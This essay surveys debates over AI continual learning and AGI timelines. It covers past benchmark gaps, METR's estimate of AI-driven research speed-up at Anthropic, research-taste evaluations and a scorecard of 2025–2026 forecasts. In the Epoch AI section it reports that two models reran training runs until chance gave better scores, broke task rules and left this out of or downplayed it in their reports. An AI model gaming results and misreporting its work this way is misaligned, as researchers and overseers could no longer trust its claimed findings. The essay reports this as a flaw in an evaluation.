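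In 2022 a much larger model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, still scored only 17% on the longer series when its prompt contained a few ordinary examples. Google researchers then wrote 14 examples that showed it how to break a command into smaller ones and solve those in order, and it scored 99.7%. Size alone hadn't closed the gap, but a small network could not have learned the method from 14 examples.

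The critics' most plainly wrong claim was about everyday physical reasoning. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 answered such questions easily 14 months later.

Progress looks slower on PIQA, a broader test in which the test-taker reads two ways of doing a household job and picks the one that would work. People get 95% right. The best model got 77% when the test came out in 2019, GPT-3 got 83% in 2020, and the largest open pretrained models of 2024 got only about 85%. Predicting in words what an object will do is also easier than handling it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel notes that people can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, while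 companies have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a model to pick up dishes. Amodei thinks training in many simulated environments might be enough for robots, without any human-like learning.

The contribution of each change is clearest in mathematics. In March 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, and found that language models solved 3 to 7% of them. If the trend they measured continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to reach 40%, so they said the field would probably need new algorithms.

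| Model | Score on MATH (%) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2021) | 5 | |
| PaLM (2022) | 9 | Three times as many weights |
| Minerva (2022) | 34 | PaLM with further training on scientific and mathematical text |
| Minerva, taking the most common of many answers | 50 | More computing per question |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 60 | Not disclosed |
| o1 (2024) | 95 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning |

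The last two figures come from OpenAI's announcement of o1. An earlier OpenAI test had put GPT-4o at 77%, so reinforcement learning may have added less than the table suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that more weights wouldn't be enough. But anyone who took this to mean that the problem would last for decades was wrong, because the new methods arrived within three and a half years. (Much harder mathematics later helped to shorten forecasts in 2026.)

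The last case is ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-square puzzles that François Chollet published in November 2019 to test whether a program can work out a new rule from a few examples. GPT-3 scored 0%, and four years of scaling brought GPT-4o to only about 5%. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt got 50% on the public puzzles by having GPT-4o write roughly 8,000 programs for each one and selecting those that reproduced the examples. That December OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that had trained on some of the public puzzles, scored 76% on a hidden set, and 88% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called it a breakthrough and said nobody could have got this result by running GPT-4 with more computing. o3 scored about 3% on a harder second version of the test, and GPT-5.2 passed 50% on it in December 2025.

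If scaling means only more weights and more text, it closed the first gap, with some help from fine-tuning, and much of the third. The other three needed a new way of prompting, training or running the model. These methods were fairly simple, though, and they worked because the pretrained model was already strong. This fits Amodei's remark, about scale plus a slightly different way of thinking, better than Lambert's "for free".

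The new methods also had narrower effects than some people had hoped. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), the first reasoning models were much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but still couldn't book a flight or organise an event. One senior employee at an AI company came to expect AGI later, because he had thought gains in those subjects might carry over to practical tasks and had seen this as a plausible route to very rapid progress. The article adds that in January 2026 many people thought newer agents such as Claude Code were changing this.

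### What the sceptic of 2023 got right

Patel wrote about this dispute before he wrote about continual learning, in a 2023 essay that takes the form of a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Skeptic says that developers are short of text by a factor of 100,000, and that nobody has shown that reinforcement learning adds to a model's underlying abilities. The Skeptic also cites SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, on which GPT-4 scored 1.7% and Claude 2 4.8%. The Believer answers that once a model succeeds 1% of the time, rewarding its successes will raise that rate to 10% and then to 90%.

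The Believer was right about reinforcement learning. By July 2025 Amodei put the best SWE-bench scores at 72 to 80%. These aren't strictly comparable with earlier scores, because the later tests mostly used problems that people had checked for fairness, and the model could run code. But the Skeptic was right that developers would need something besides ordinary text. Patel gave 70% odds that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would produce AGI by 2040.

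Another of the Skeptic's complaints has held up better. A child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, but nobody can give a model one copy of Copernicus and have it apply the idea wherever it matters. MIT's SEAL experiments ran into the same problem in 2025 and reduced it with a new method in which the model first rewrites the material.

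### Forgetting after 37 years

The oldest claim that still holds is that neural networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other digits. They then taught it to add two, and it could no longer add one. Networks have since become hundreds of millions of times larger, but in September 2026 Charlie O'Neill still reported the problem in models that get many small updates for one company.

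It isn't clear that larger models forget less. Transformer mentions evidence that larger language models may forget more, while Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that larger networks forget less. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) offers a way to reconcile such findings. Researchers call training "lazy" if a network mostly recombines features it already has, and "rich" if it builds new ones. A network learning to recognise a new breed of dog can lazily combine its existing detectors for fur and ears, or it can change the detectors themselves, which may make it worse at recognising other animals. The paper found that widening a network reduces forgetting only when it makes the training lazier.

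If this holds for language models, a bigger model may forget less partly because it changes less when it learns. That would suit a job that combines existing skills in a new way, such as choosing clips with bold openings, but not scientific work that requires new concepts. Sutton told Sequoia that forgetting is "totally curable", but he meant with a different training algorithm, not a larger network.

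### Fixed weights as a design choice

All five tests above measure what a model can do with the weights it has. A company can make its next model ten times larger, and the weights will still stay the same after release unless somebody writes software to change them. Steven Byrnes makes this point in the discussion below *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. If a language model did go on learning, he writes, the learning would come from "PyTorch code that assembles data and runs SGD in a loop", and not from imitating people. (PyTorch is common software for training networks, and SGD is the standard procedure for adjusting weights.)

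This is a good reply to the idea that continual learning will emerge without anyone building it. It is a weaker reply to Amodei's version, because people can write such a loop and have done so. The self-distillation method SDFT, for example, improved relative to ordinary fine-tuning as models grew, so scale can make the loop work better once somebody has built it.

Building a good continual learner is harder than Byrnes's description makes it sound. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that an AI would have to collect its own training data from arbitrary experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and add what it learned without overwriting old memories. Existing methods depend on people to supply neatly packaged data. Liu thought Google's Nested Learning was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, its lead researcher,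 also doubted it was enough.

### Patel moves the goalposts

Patel accepts most of the optimists' account of past progress but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he writes that the field keeps solving what people thought were the last obstacles, including general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning. He says that if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. Because it couldn't, he thinks it is rational to conclude that the old definition of AGI was too narrow. He now defines AGI as an AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

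He expects to be naming another missing ingredient by 2030. He predicts that AI companies will by then have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but still won't have automated all knowledge work. In his view, models are becoming impressive at the rate forecast by people who expect AGI soon, but useful only at the rate forecast by people with long timelines.

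Revising a definition after a failed prediction is reasonable, and Patel's position remains testable because anyone can count jobs and revenue. But the revision weakens his June argument that continual learning was the main thing keeping AI out of most jobs, and that solving it would suddenly raise the models' value. By December he was treating it as one obstacle in a series of unknown length. When he asked Amodei in February why there wouldn't be more missing pieces, Amodei answered that continual learning might not be a barrier at all.

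Patel's evidence that models weren't useful also has a problem. He wrote that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low for AGI, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Amodei said Anthropic's revenue alone had reached $9 to 10 billion in 2025, so the industry's gap was closer to three orders of magnitude. Anthropic's revenue had also grown about tenfold in each of the previous two years. Three more years like that would close a thousandfold gap, though Amodei expected growth to slow. Revenue in 2025 was still low enough to support Patel's argument, but its growth doesn't look like what people with long timelines had predicted.

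Amodei blames part of the gap on slow adoption. Any developer can start using Claude Code at once, but a large company needs approval from its lawyers and security staff, and its leaders have to explain the cost to managers and plan how to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers. Patel calls this explanation "cope". Borrowing an argument from Byrnes, he says that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and that an AI with human abilities would be easier to integrate because it could read a company's files in minutes. The delays Amodei describes are real, but at tenfold growth a year, a one-year delay accounts for only a factor of ten. The obvious explanation for the rest of the gap is that the models lack some abilities.

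Patel doubted that continual learning would be solved on a particular day, as a benchmark can be. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning was powerful, but developers are still improving it, and no one has declared it solved. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years.

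### What if AGI needs a new paradigm?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, written in 2026, Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument the sceptics' claim that language models can never become AGI. He denies that AGI must therefore be far away.

His estimate uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. It had been the latest advance of its size for nine years, so the median wait for the next one is nine more. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is 16. Alexander then gives a 25% chance of three years or less for the first and five for the second. He doesn't show the calculation, but his figures fit the usual formula, in which a is the time since the last advance and t is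 the further wait:

chance that the next advance arrives within t years = t / (a + t)

With a = 9 and t = 3, the formula gives 3/12, or 25%. For 2032, the year by which Patel gave even odds of AI learning on the job, it gives 6/15, or 40%. It also gives a 25% chance that the wait will exceed 27 years, which Alexander doesn't mention. He thinks the rule overestimates the wait, because the number of AI researchers is growing fast and AI will soon help them.

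The expected wait depends on how big the missing advance is. Alexander's list of landmarks ends with RL-trained reasoning in 2024. If continual learning takes an advance of that size, the formula gives a median wait of only two years. The new methods that solved MATH and ARC-AGI-1 were of this smaller kind. But Karpathy thought that three to five major changes were still to come, and waiting for several in succession would take longer than waiting for one.

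Alexander also argues that a new paradigm might not interrupt progress. AI companies have little reason to risk one while scaling still works. If it stops working, they will spend a few months trying ideas they already have, and then "scaling will continue from wherever it left off". ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he says developers spent most of that time building larger computers, which now exist.

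This assumes that good ideas are available. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1* thought that people who doubt that language models will reach AGI have no strong reason to expect a much better paradigm within 5 or 10 years, since neuroscience is an old field and hasn't produced one. A new paradigm might also start out less capable than language models, as Khurram Javed expects Oak Lab's to. Plentiful computing power would help it catch up sooner, but progress would still pause. Alexander makes a good case that needing a new paradigm doesn't necessarily mean AGI is decades away, but his case for expecting no delay is weaker.

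### How far to move a forecast

Laplace's rule of succession offers a simple way to use the record. After n successes in n trials, it puts the chance of another at (n + 1)/(n + 2). With five gaps closed out of five, the chance that the next one will close too is 6/7, or 86%. Adding two claims that have lasted, that models forget and that they need enormous amounts of data, lowers it to 6/9, or 67%. The choice of cases matters more than the formula. People remember the gaps for which somebody wrote a short test, and developers can easily train for an ability that a short test can measure. A short test can't measure whether a model gets better at a job over six months, so that ability is harder to train for.

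The record is more informative about timing. Scores near or above the human level came roughly 8 years after the claim for Winograd schemas, 4½ for SCAN, 3½ for MATH and 5 for ARC-AGI-1. For LeCun's table, a correct answer came after roughly 1 year. The median of the five is 4½ years, which, counted from Patel's June 2025 essay, gives a date around the end of 2029. This estimate leaves out the gaps that never closed, which biases it early, but money and the number of researchers have grown, which biases it late.

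The past cases are a reason to move Patel's 2032 forecast perhaps two years earlier, and to expect a modest new training method on top of large language models. They give little support to Douglas's forecast that continual learning would be solved in 2026, since only one of the five gaps closed that quickly. They aren't evidence for or against Patel's worry that something else will turn out to be missing once continual learning is solved, because none of the five tests measured whether a model could keep a job.

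## 2026: Why forecasts shortened, and how the 2025 predictions fared

The record of earlier gaps in AI capabilities suggests that continual learning could arrive around 2030 if people keep doing the research. The forecasters who shortened their timelines most in 2026 assume that AI will do much of it.

### Ten years of research in two

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in June 2025 that AI could bring continual learning sooner by speeding up research. If continual learning is ten years of research away at the current pace and AI makes research five times as fast, it would arrive in two years. At the time, he gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028.

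The fivefold speed-up has to apply to research as a whole. If AI did four-fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, ten years of research would take two years. If AI did only half of the work, the same research would take at least five years, however fast the AI was.

A reader who made the same case to Patel in the comments on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* also described how continual learning develops in Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027*. At first, companies just update their models more often, monthly and then weekly. Partway through 2027, automated research leads them to a more principled and humanlike way of learning. The reader still expected something like this to happen, but later than in the scenario.

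Patel called it "super implausible" that AI systems that can't learn as a child does would discover how to build one that can. But building a system that learns this way takes a different ability from learning this way. His objection is stronger if a research project takes months, because an AI researcher that forgets each session has to rely on its notes.

### What changed Patel's mind, and what didn't

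Less than a year later, Patel accepted automated research as the likely route. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 was plausible. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

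Progress in mathematics persuaded him most. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026, an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that days after Patel's essay, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that others have since verified it.

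Toby Ord had pointed out that AI was automating proof, but that there was very little evidence it could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He thinks this inability matters even less in AI research, because an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, while mathematicians want to understand something. In his view, most progress in deep learning came from connecting known ideas and persistently trying them out. He gives the transformer as an example. Many researchers saw the advantages of attention before 2017, and Sholto Douglas argues that somebody could have invented the whole design two years earlier.

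Patel's opinion of the models themselves hardly changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that they were still worse than people at almost everything, and that their poor ability to learn made them less productive. GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor". He now expects that narrow skill at AI research will be enough to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that the resulting systems will have the general ability GPT-6 lacks.

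### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Patel's first piece of evidence was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

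METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when every developer's models were included, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

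METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help its competitors.

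With 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. On the lower figure of 1.4, it would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. What this does to ten years of research depends heavily on whether the speed-up keeps growing:

| Speed-up from AI | Time needed for ten years of research |
|---|---|
| 1.3, constant | 7.7 years |
| 1.7, constant | 5.9 years |
| 1.7 at first, doubling every year | 2.3 years |
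| 5, constant | 2 years |

Counted from November 2026, the period in the second row ends in late 2032, the year Patel picked in June 2025. So METR's estimate of the present pace doesn't by itself justify a much earlier date. The shorter forecasts depend on something like the third row, and on faster progress on benchmarks bringing faster progress towards learning a job, which METR didn't measure.

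### Better judgement about experiments

One reason to expect the speed-up to grow is that models are getting better at deciding which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this separately from programming skill:

1. The model under test reads a research problem, for example in pretraining or fine-tuning, and describes an experiment in words.
2. A second agent, the same in every test, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the result.
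3. The model interprets the report and designs the next experiment. It can continue until it has used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same limits and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt set the standard. If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to match what the best expert achieved in 40, its multiplier is 2.

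Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 relative to the experts' best scores, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much faster at matching an expert's result, but their ability to surpass it has improved less.

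Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. None included a component absent from the published literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts invented no new components either. Of their submissions, 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned an existing one, and 8% modified a component. This supports Patel's view that a lot of AI research is combining known ideas. Some recent progress on continual learning also fits this view, since SDFT combined distillation with in-context learning, which were both years old.

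One of the models' weaknesses was judging whether a result was real. In the best human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

### Could AI have invented SDPO?

Epoch AI's test comes closest to the question that divided Patel and Kokotajlo, because models had to find a possible ingredient of continual learning. The target was SDPO, the method that trains a model on feedback such as error messages. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new training method, which had to beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access.

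On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. This fell to 15% after Epoch AI accounted for the method slowing down training and excluded the parts that broke the task's rules. Even that 15% seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't help.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. This is a serious problem for the comparison with mathematics, because a proof checker rejects a false proof however often a model submits it, while a lucky training run looks like a discovery until somebody repeats it.

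Two newer models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by starting from a partial copy of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce SDPO but gave up after several bad results, so a shortage of ideas wasn't the only problem.

The test sets a high standard, because SDPO is a published success and many human teams given the same computing power would probably fail to find anything as good. SDPO is also only one method. Still, the test is the most direct evidence that AI could not discover continual learning without people in October 2026.

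In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reported a similar result. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

None of this contradicts METR, because a company can move much faster if agents do the engineering while people choose the questions. *Technical primer*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that companies still worked this way at the end of November. But the division of labour was changing quickly. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

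### Is choosing the measure the hard part?

Cindy Wu replied to Patel on X that he had skipped the main difficulty. She argued that before AI can improve a score, someone has to define one that captures the goal and that a model can't game, and she called this "most of the game of making AGI".

Patel answered that good measures already exist. Developers can check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematics problems it solves. He added that a real advance in learning improves results on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it proved good at generating images too.

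Wu also thought that good measures need data and practice environments that are costly to make. On this point, Patel could cite his experiment with Jerry Han, in which better data explained more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. The data improved mostly through better filtering and better synthetic text. AI researchers can do that work without experts from other fields, so he expects automated researchers to be able to do it too.

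In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn tested Wu's objection on four tasks by hiding the scoring method, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts knew the scoring method. If hiding the scoring method does halve the multiplier, a trend that doubles every three months would make up the loss in three months.

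However, it is easier to guess how somebody else will score a model than to decide what it means to learn a job. Patel's own test of continual learning takes six months and depends on his opinion of a video editor. A researcher who relied on it could complete only two rounds of experiments a year. Automated research would need a faster substitute, such as unfamiliar games, but a model could master those without learning what a podcast's audience likes. Patel's reply is convincing for AI progress in general but less convincing for continual learning, the ability he says is missing.

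### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had previously given even odds that it would happen before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would likely happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such an AI would have to be able to edit Patel's videos, so this is also a forecast about continual learning or a substitute for it.

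They used several methods. Simple extrapolations of recent trends put the automated researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model simulates many possible futures. In half of the simulations where AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, the automated researcher arrived by February 2027.

That result depends on a small and unusual set of simulated futures. Before METR's report, even the version of the model that predicted the fastest progress gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If the true overall figure is 1.3, which METR wouldn't find surprising, AI's contribution is only about 1.24, and the case for 2027 is much weaker. Lifland and colleagues couldn't say with confidence why their model had been wrong.

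The group's forecasts had already shortened that year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the November revision went in the right direction, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asked whether people should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. This was a reasonable question, since the companies' own statements had suggested an acceleration months earlier.

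Ege Erdil, the Google DeepMind researcher who expects full automation only around 2040, told Patel that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo concerns the feedback loop. Kokotajlo thinks that even if the supply of chips and real-world data stays about the same, better AI will more likely than not produce enormous progress within three years by continually finding better ways to use it. Erdil puts the chance at 10 to 20% because he finds the evidence too thin. Kokotajlo still believes that after such progress, limitations such as models' need for huge amounts of data "will melt away relatively quickly". He made the same argument in June 2025, and it remains a prediction because nobody has yet automated the research.

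John Schulman gave Patel a reason for doubt in September. He said that a new model amazes people but starts to feel dumb after about a month, and that the tasks it does badly hold back everything else. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times as productive. Asked in the same conversation why the world might still look ordinary in 2036, Beren Millidge thought this unlikely, but his default explanation was that skills learned in training fail to generalise and continual learning turns out to be extremely hard.

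Williams is also sceptical of the speed that Kokotajlo expects, partly because changes of this size are rare. He admits that sceptics have a poor record of predicting what AI can do. In 2022 a group of forecasters with good track records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will fail at some task. It is weaker evidence about how long AI will take to learn whole jobs, because an Olympiad has a clear score and AI can practise for it.

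### What companies have released

Douglas made the boldest prediction about continual learning. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction*, he told the No Priors podcast that it would be solved "in a satisfying way in 2026". He also expected Anthropic to offer a virtual co-worker that would join a company's meetings and all its Slack channels.

Agents like that co-worker do exist, but the ones whose workings are public rely on notes. In a sponsor's message for his September episode, Patel said that his team uses Grok Bot, which reads his comments on a rough cut, consults "a file of my preferences" and suggests edits and clips. An advertisement is poor evidence of how well the product works, but this one does show an agent using saved text to do part of the job in his original example, with human editors still on the staff. Cursor goes further by training its programming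 model on what users do, but all users get the same model.

It is harder to be sure that no leading lab has released a general model that updates its weights by learning from each user's work, since a lab could do this without announcing it. The available evidence suggests that none has. In September, Millidge, who builds models himself, described continual learning as unsolved. In November, Patel was still complaining about models' ability to learn, and he would have had good reason to mention a product that fixed the problem.

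Douglas was therefore almost certainly wrong by the usual meaning of "solved". He could claim partial success only if better notes count as a satisfying solution.

### The predictions so far

Most of the dated predictions haven't come due yet. This is how they stood in early December 2026:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028 | Open |
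| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032 | Open, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030 |
| Patel, December 2025 | AI companies will probably release something in 2026 that they call continual learning | Unclear; Cursor's frequent updates come close, but it isn't a general model |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years | Open, but his newer forecast is shorter |
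| Patel, December 2025 | By 2030 AI earns hundreds of billions of dollars but hasn't automated all knowledge work | Open, but hard to reconcile with his newer forecast |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors, April 2025 | AI improves at the pace described in *AI 2027* | Too fast so far, at about 75% of the predicted pace by July 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Even odds of flexible online learning by the end of 2028 | Open |
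| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Even odds by mid-2028 that an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Open |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Learning on the job starts to appear within a year or two | Partly right if notes count |
| Douglas, May 2025 | A "drop-in white collar worker", very likely within two years | Due in May 2027 |
| Douglas, late 2025 | Continual learning solved in a satisfying way in 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
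| Amodei, February 2026 | A good chance that Anthropic works out within a year or two how to make a single model learn on the job | Open |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario. They first estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, then raised this to about 75% as more data came in. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. AI could be ahead on this measure and behind on the scenario's others, but METR's figure is also much less certain than most of the numbers behind the earlier grade.

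Whatever happens, the three even-odds forecasts from 2025 will be little evidence of who is the better forecaster. Kokotajlo's date for flexible learning will still be informative, because it depends on his argument that faster research will quickly supply the missing ability. If automated research arrives in 2027 and models still can't learn a job by the end of 2028, that argument will look much weaker.
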